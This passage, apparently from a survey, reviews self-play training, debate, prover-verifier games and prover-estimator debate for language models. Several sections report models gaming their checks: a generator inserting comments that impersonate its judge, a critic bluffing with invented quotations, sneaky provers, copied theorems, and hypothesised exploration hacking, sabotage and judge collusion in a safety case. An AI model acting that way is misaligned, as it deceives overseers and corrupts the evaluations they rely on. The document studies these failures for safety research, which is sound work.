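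*RLAC* tested how much the validator matters by replacing its verdicts with random ones. Training with random verdicts lowered the share of correct facts from the untrained model's 61.9% to 60.7%, whereas training with accurate verdicts raised it to 81.7%. The contest between generator and critic therefore doesn't improve accuracy by itself. The fall is small compared with the collapses above, probably because random errors don't consistently favour one kind of answer.

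A learned reward model did worse than the validator. Training the larger generator on the reward model's scores raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 72.3%, compared with 88.9% for *RLAC*. The generator also kept moving away from its starting policy without a matching gain in accuracy.

*RLAC* also covers programming, where the critic proposes a test case that the generated program might fail. Training raised the average coding benchmark score of a seven-billion-parameter generator, already trained to follow instructions, from 55.1 to 56.6. A rival method that ran a fixed set of tests reached 55.9 and used about 7.86 million test runs, compared with 192,000 for *RLAC*. As with other stale critics, freezing this critic made it less useful. The share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%.

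The check can fail in two ways. The validator only checks errors that the critic names, so a generator can still be rewarded for the ones the critic misses. The validator can also be wrong. The dataset used in the coding experiments, for example, contains noisy and incomplete tests. *RLAC* still improved the average there, so an outside check can help even if it's imperfect.

### Rewarding useful tasks

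An outside check on answers doesn't ensure that the proposer writes useful tasks. Most proposers earn more for harder tasks, but two equally hard tasks can teach very different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards a task for changing the generator in a useful direction. If $g$ is the gradient of the generator's loss on a verified solution to the task, and $g_{\rm ref}$ is the gradient on reference problems, the reward is

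$$\cos(g,g_{\rm ref})=\frac{g\cdot g_{\rm ref}}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\rm ref}\|}.$$

It is close to 1 if a small training step on the task moves the weights in almost the same direction as a step on the reference problems.

In programming self-play with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, replacing *Absolute Zero*'s difficulty reward with this one raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% on coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. Each figure averages three runs. The mathematics result is uncertain because the new method's runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A single run that didn't train the proposer scored 48.0% on mathematics, so the difficulty reward may not have helped there.

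*CompassPlay* also trained a proposer to write theorems for a generator to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. The proposer saw a theorem that the generator had already proved, and the proof of that theorem supplied the reference gradient. The proposer could then easily earn a high reward by copying the theorem, since a copy has almost the same gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near copies, many with only the names changed. The proofs of these copies were correct, so Lean accepted them.

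To discourage this, the researchers multiplied the reward by $1-J$, where $J$ is the share of distinct words and symbols that the proposal and the original have in common. A near copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 now gets a reward of 0.095, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.3 gets 0.28. The share of near copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 on.

The corrected method matched the difficulty reward's final result with 40% less computing time, though after 150 iterations the two had proved almost the same number of theorems, 2,031 and 2,010. Each method had only one run. Even with the proposer that copied, the generator proved an average of three more theorems than with the difficulty reward. With correct proofs as the outside check, a degenerate proposer mostly wasted effort.

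Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found other limits in *Absolute Zero*'s training. The model's outputs became less varied over time, though more slowly when the proposer was frozen. Rewarding the proposer for tasks with a 50% success rate, as in *R-Zero*, lowered final accuracy by 2%. The trained model did better than the starting model with a few attempts per problem. With many attempts it did slightly worse, though this difference could be due to chance. This suggests training mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

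### When no program can check the answer

Documents can replace a program as the outside check when the answer is recorded somewhere, as Wikipedia does in *RLAC*. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes SPICE, a self-play method that retrieves passages from a large collection and writes questions whose answers are based on them. This kind of check covers only what the documents contain, and it can't determine whether an essay is well argued.

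R-Few, the main method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, keeps *R-Zero*'s loop but shows the proposer human-written examples and mixes human questions into the training set. This should keep the proposer's questions sensible, but it doesn't check the answers to new questions.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) proposes rewards based on expert demonstrations, feedback from an environment and written scoring criteria. Demonstrations and environmental feedback bring in information from outside the training loop. Written criteria do so only in part, because a model still has to apply them. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that a judge model's competence limits the rewards it can give.

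Chu and colleagues try to improve the judge without human labels by training it on pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them. In one kind of pair, the generator's answer always ranks above the proposer's, because only the generator was trained to answer well. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above the generator's direct answer. The judge's scores don't influence these labels, so training can't simply reinforce its existing preferences.

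The method kept improving for at least ten iterations. It beat the baselines by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. Chu and colleagues attribute the sustained improvement mainly to training the judge. However, the judge was already a reward model with eight billion parameters before this training began.

The labels aren't an outside check, because their accuracy depends on the models. If the generator starts writing longer answers that are no better, they still rank above the proposer's. The judge can then learn to prefer length and reward the generator for more of it. Subtasks may also produce a worse answer if the proposer divides the problem badly. Training could be stable and still settle on a wrong result, as with the toy judge pulled towards a wrong value. The gains on checkable tasks suggest that this didn't happen much within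 ten iterations.

When checking every answer is too expensive, people can grade a random sample. A hundred answers would be enough to reveal a change like the one in Pu and colleagues' experiment, where a 5% leak widened the gap between reward and accuracy while test accuracy still looked normal. If the grades aren't used in the reward, the models also can't learn to exploit the graders.

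## Debate and prover-verifier training

Debate is a training method for questions whose answers can't be checked independently, and where the person or model judging them may be less capable than the generator. The generator gives an answer, a critic of similar ability argues against it, and a weaker judge decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who introduced debate in 2018, expected true claims to be easier to defend than false ones, so that a generator trained to win would learn to answer truthfully.

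This reasoning assumes that both sides play skillfully. A generator can win with wrong answers if its critic hasn't yet learned to find the flaws, so the value of debate depends on how well both sides play when training ends.

### Convergence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by faking results. Their argument rests on four claims:

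1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. Errors that are this rare can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim covers only models at or near equilibrium, so the argument fails if the models are still cycling. It would still fail if the average iterate converged, because the agent in use is always a single checkpoint.

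The first claim has three parts, and the evidence proposed for each has gaps.

| What the developer must show | Proposed evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power can play an approximate global equilibrium | a mathematical proof | the proof may not carry over to trained networks |
| Training has settled at a local equilibrium | shrinking gains from further training, and outputs that look reasonable | a flat reward curve is also compatible with cycling |
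| This local equilibrium is also an approximate global one | fast algorithms for games small enough to write out as a table, and exploration guarantees | debate between language models is not such a game, and nobody has robust exploration guarantees |

An exploration guarantee is evidence that the models aren't missing strategies that would earn much more reward. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a critic might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

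One proposed test is to freeze the generator, keep training the critic, and see whether the generator's reward falls. This estimates half of the duality gap, but it can fail here because a critic that held back during the original run could also hold back during the test. Other proposals include training a model to predict the gains from further exploration, and giving a trusted model many attempts at each question to see what reward was available.

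Buhl and colleagues say that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. They say they have weak evidence that training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time, and no good evidence that it won't get stuck at a worse solution.

### Who commits first

Even exact convergence is useless if the game has the wrong equilibria. In a prover-verifier game, the generator (the prover) always argues for the answer "yes", and the critic (the verifier) learns from true labels to give the right answer. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) want a critic that some generator can convince whenever the answer is "yes", but that no generator can convince when the answer is "no".

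In one example, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The generator learns to send the plus sign's coordinates, and the critic learns to look there. If there is no plus sign, the generator sends the coordinates of the most similar patch, and the critic rejects it.

Whether the equilibria have these properties depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the critic commits first, it can choose to accept only valid evidence, and supplying valid evidence whenever it exists is then a best response for the generator. Anil and colleagues prove that with this order, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if it has both properties.

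If the generator commits first, it does best by sending an uninformative message. Suppose half the answers are "yes" and the critic can't solve the problems alone. An optimal critic gives "yes" its true probability given the message, so these probabilities average one half whatever the generator sends. The generator's loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. That function curves upwards, so the average loss is lowest when the probability never varies. An uninformative message gives a loss of 0.69 on every question. Honest evidence would reduce the loss to zero on half the questions but make it infinite on the rest. The paper calls this failure "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation tactic.

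If the generator and critic commit to their strategies at the same time, every good outcome is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some bad ones. In one bad equilibrium, the critic ignores the generator, the generator gains nothing by sending useful messages, and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Every order of commitment also fails if the critic receives the specific question before choosing its strategy, because it can then choose to always give that question's answer.

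These results complicate the usual advice to train the critic faster. In the two-speed theory, the faster learner acts as the follower, so a critic that should commit first needs to learn more slowly than the generator. Slower learning may still not be enough, because in this general-sum game the critic's ordinary gradient leaves out how the generator's response will affect the critic's own loss.

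Anil and colleagues show that gradient training on a small communication problem converges to the equilibria of the simultaneous game, but they show only local convergence for the critic-first game. In larger experiments, they froze the trained critic and optimised messages directly to fool it, but its answers remained reliable.

### Repeated rounds with language models

Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems. In each round, the critic trains on labelled solutions from a mixture of earlier generators and learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The generator then trains against this critic in two roles. In both roles it earns reward when the critic accepts its solution, but the solution must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

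The critic became harder to fool over the training rounds. People with limited time checked the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on, but checked the sneaky ones less accurately. A generator trained to fool one critic can therefore become better at fooling other readers, even as that critic improves.

A decoupled version from February 2026 restarts the models in every round and weights round $i$ by $2^i$. After a restart, the critic learns about old opponents only from the mixture of earlier rounds, and this weighting gives the oldest rounds little influence. The newest round in the mixture always outweighs all the earlier ones combined. With five rounds, the newest makes up 52% of the mixture and the first makes up 3%.

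In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always make the best response to a history weighted in this way still cycle through the three moves, much as they do when they remember only the last move. Cycling is easier to avoid in school mathematics, because a critic that recognised every wrong solution would never need to change. Such a short memory could still hurt if the critic has limited capacity and forgets how to spot old tricks as it learns to spot new ones.

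### Prover-estimator debate

When a claim is too complex for a person to judge directly, the generator can split it into subclaims, and the debate can continue on one of them until a person can check what remains. But a dishonest generator can choose the split so that nobody can find the error.

Suppose the generator claims that a large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both models run a fast test, which shows that the number isn't prime. The generator then divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these four subclaims is false, but finding it requires factoring the number, which can take impossibly long. A critic that must identify the false subclaim will usually lose, even though the test showed that the original claim is false. This is called the obfuscated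 arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the critic's task. Their critic, the "estimator", doesn't have to find the error. It only has to give sensible probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

1. The generator states its answer, and the critic estimates the probability that the original claim is true.
2. The generator splits the claim into subclaims and bets that the critic's estimate was too high or too low, or declines to bet.
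3. The critic gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims, and these settle the bet.
4. The generator picks one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat. At the last level, human judgement settles the bet.

The generator also earns a small initial reward for agreeing with the critic's first estimate. In every later round, the critic loses what the generator wins.

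In the prime-number example, the critic can assign each of the four subclaims a 75% probability of being true, on the assumption that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be that one. This is consistent with its estimate that the number isn't prime, so the generator gains nothing from the first bet. If the generator then picks a subclaim at random and bets that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the remaining time, which averages to zero. To profit, it would have to locate the factor.

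Conversely, a dishonest critic that gives low probabilities to true claims must eventually either contradict itself or have its probabilities checked by the human judge, and a generator that knows the answers can exploit this.

### Stability and the size of the payoffs

An honest generator is guaranteed to win only if its argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If two thirds of a set of studies support a drug, the conclusion that a majority support it has $\rho=4$, because reversing it requires overturning a quarter of the supporting studies. A proof with ten steps that must all hold has $\rho=10$, and the critic can cast doubt on the whole proof by slightly lowering its estimate that each step is correct.

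Let $d$ be the number of times the generator splits a claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds:

- If the generator can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, its expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the critic does.
- Against any generator, some critic holds the average payoff to at most $p/\rho^{d+1}+\eta$, where $p$ is the share of questions the generator answers correctly and $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the critic uses more computing power.

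The second bound holds even for unstable arguments, so instability reduces usefulness but not safety. The critic may reject a correct argument that is unstable, but a generator can't gain on average from an unstable false one. The generator therefore answers almost all questions correctly in any approximate leader-follower equilibrium where it leads, provided that it can complete stable arguments for almost all of the questions.

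With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, a generator that is always right earns at least $1/256$, or about 0.004, while a single bet in the last round can be worth up to 1. The theorem guarantees 90% correct answers only if training gets within about 0.00008 of equilibrium and the generator has stable arguments for all but about 0.008% of questions. If the payoffs of individual debates have a standard deviation of 0.1, measuring the average payoff to within 0.00008 takes about 1.6 million debates. These are worst-case figures, and training might work without meeting them.

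The critic's computing power must also grow eightfold for each extra subclaim per split, because the critic has to represent every combination of answers. The theory therefore suits arguments that split each claim into only a few parts.

A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original preprint's definition of stability. Before this protocol was published, Buhl and colleagues had designed their safety case with it in mind.

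### Existence without a training method

The proof shows that a good critic exists, but not that training will find it. It constructs the critic by gradient descent on those differences between the critic's probabilities and the truth that the generator can detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure, because every step needs the true answers.

For training, they rely on standard methods that converge to leader-follower equilibria, and they recommend several critic updates for every generator update. Training the critic much faster does make the generator the leader, but only at a local equilibrium, whereas their theorem requires the critic's response to be close to the best of all possible responses.

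They also suggest that a developer can tell from the generator's payoff whether training has succeeded. This works only if the critic is close to its best response, because a generator can earn a high payoff with wrong answers against a weak critic.

The generator leads in prover-estimator debate, although Anil and colleagues found that order useless in their game. The right order depends on the rewards, so no single order suits every kind of debate. In Anil and colleagues' game, the generator always argues for "yes", so it gains by keeping the critic ignorant. In prover-estimator debate, the generator chooses which answer to defend and earns its initial reward by agreeing with a well-informed critic.

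### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The generator and critic both started from a one-billion-parameter language model. In place of human judgement, two larger commercial models judged the end of each debate repeatedly, and a majority vote combined their verdicts.

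Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The critic trained in every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its predicted probability and the truth. The generator trained only in every fifth iteration, with a penalty for moving away from its starting policy.

Neither model learned much. The critic's Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The generator's average reward was mostly negative. In runs with three- and eight-billion-parameter models, the critic's score still fluctuated and the generator's reward stayed near zero. The eight-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations.

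In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the critic gave probabilities near 50% at every level. A model that always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, whether the claim is true or false.

Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't match what gradient training can learn, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their generator barely changed during training, so their measurements don't support the claim in their abstract that the models converged to degenerate strategies that exploited the critic or conveyed no information. The generator's divergence from its starting policy stayed almost flat, and Guan and Hou say that a frozen generator would probably have behaved much the same.

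The failure has simpler explanations. The generator received one update every five iterations, so it had at most 20 updates in 100 iterations. Its reward was noisy and only weakly related to correctness, and nothing in training directly taught it to write coherent subclaims. Guan and Hou list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes, which weakens their claim that scale wasn't the main problem.

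The experiment also departed from the theory. The critic learned from the commercial models' labels instead of from winning the game, so the two models' rewards were not opposed. The experiment checked the final subclaims repeatedly to reflect the stability requirement. Repeated checks make the verdicts more reliable, but they can't change how errors in subclaims affect the conclusion, which is what stability concerns. The paper gives no accuracy results for its two trained comparison methods, so it can't show whether this form of debate did worse than a simpler one.

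The result is best read as a failure to start learning, so we can't infer from it where a working version would converge. But it points to two preconditions that the theory takes for granted. The generator must be able to split a claim sensibly, and the critic must be able to estimate probabilities for statements in ordinary language. Guan and Hou suggest establishing both before training the models together.

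### Debate with a frozen judge

Simpler forms of debate have trained successfully. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both generator and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The generator writes a solution, the critic writes one critique, and a weaker frozen model votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. In the debate runs, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

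Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts correlated steadily less with the truth. Among other tricks, the generator inserted comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before for much longer, and the generator kept its gains.

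| Training | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% | 1 |

The difference in peak accuracy is small, and the paper acknowledges that its statistical test overstates the certainty of the result because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent. Maintaining peak accuracy matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

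Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycling by testing generators against critics from slightly earlier and later in the run. At first, later versions of each model did better against the same opponent. This pattern faded after about 25% of the run for the critic and 40% for the generator, roughly when accuracy levelled off. The researchers saw no clear cycling.

In a slow cycle, each version would keep gaining against recent opponents, so the fading of that pattern is useful evidence against one. But each version faced only opponents from within 5% of the run, earlier or later, so the test can't show whether the final generator would still beat an early critic. The researchers had also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep joint training stable, and smaller steps make any remaining cycle slower and harder to see. They didn't report training a new critic against the frozen final generator,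 so the duality gap is unknown.

Other experiments suggest that the rewards influenced where training ended more than the starting point did. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. By then it behaved the same way as a critic whose prompt told it to attack. In another test, a prompt told the generator to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and the generator reached a similar peak accuracy to one without it. However, a prompt is easier to override than a goal that a model has learned.

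A further experiment weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began bluffing by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply to the critique made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply. A reply made no difference with the standard judge.

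### When the critic fools the judge

The stable runs depended on limiting each critique to 50 to 150 words. In preliminary runs without this limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate will probably train the critic to fool the judge unless the developer restricts the players. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

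They compare their results with another experiment from 2026, in which a model with 30 billion parameters debated solutions to easier mathematics problems before a frozen judge. The generator's answers became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

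The generator could improve while the judge got worse because training compared several solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more on average. The generator would lose this training signal only if the judge rejected every solution. These accuracy curves come from a single random seed, so they illustrate a failure but don't measure how often it occurs.

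The results of the two experiments are more similar than their conclusions suggest, since in both an unrestricted critic won by exploiting the judge. In only one experiment did the developers find a restriction that prevented this. Kenton and colleagues also used harder problems and more capable models, so it is difficult to say how much the word limit alone contributed.

In an earlier study with a more encouraging result, *Training language models to win debates with self-play improves judge accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a single model to persuade the judge, without an opponent, didn't make the judge more accurate. Each debater defended an assigned answer, so both could use the same rhetorical tricks, and the effects may have cancelled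 out. When one model always attacks, by contrast, a judge swayed by harsh language makes errors in one direction. However, assigning answers makes half the debaters argue for a false one, and the training can't teach a generator to choose better answers.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs to learn. According to Kenton and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gould and co-authors imitated training by picking the best of several outputs, and found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. Neither comparison settles the question, because picking the best output can't produce behaviour the original model never shows, and Kenton and colleagues give no figures for their frozen-critic runs.

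### Training the judge as well

If a critic exploits the judge, the obvious response is to train the judge too. A judge trained on past debates with known answers could learn to stop favoring long or angry critiques, and the critic would then have to find real errors to win.

One result suggests that the frozen judge was limiting training. Kenton and colleagues used true labels to train a critic in two ways on solutions from a frozen generator. When the critic acted as the judge and was rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When it had to convince the frozen judge of the right answer, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

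However, training the judge would add a third player with its own objective, so the theory of two-player zero-sum games would no longer apply. In the three-learner toy system, a judge pulled towards the truth made the other two learners converge, while a judge whose objective was aligned with the critic's made all three diverge. Developers should therefore not reward the judge for siding with successful critiques.

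The judge would also need labels to train on. Where true answers are available, the developer could use them to reward the generator directly, which gave the highest accuracy in the mathematics experiment. Training the judge makes more sense if it can learn from checkable questions and then judge uncheckable ones, but Buhl and colleagues warn that reliability in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. If the labels came from the judge's own past verdicts, all three models could settle on the same mistakes.

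The safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses a model to imitate human judges. They are concerned that a capable model might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. Keeping the judge weak and frozen makes this less likely, but the system could then exploit the judge's biases.

As a compromise, the developer could retrain the judge between rounds and freeze it during each one, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their critic. The generator and critic would play a fixed game in each round, and the developer could include old debates in the judge's training data to keep earlier tricks from working again. After each round, the developer could freeze the new judge, train a fresh critic to mislead it, and count how often the critic succeeds on questions with known answers.
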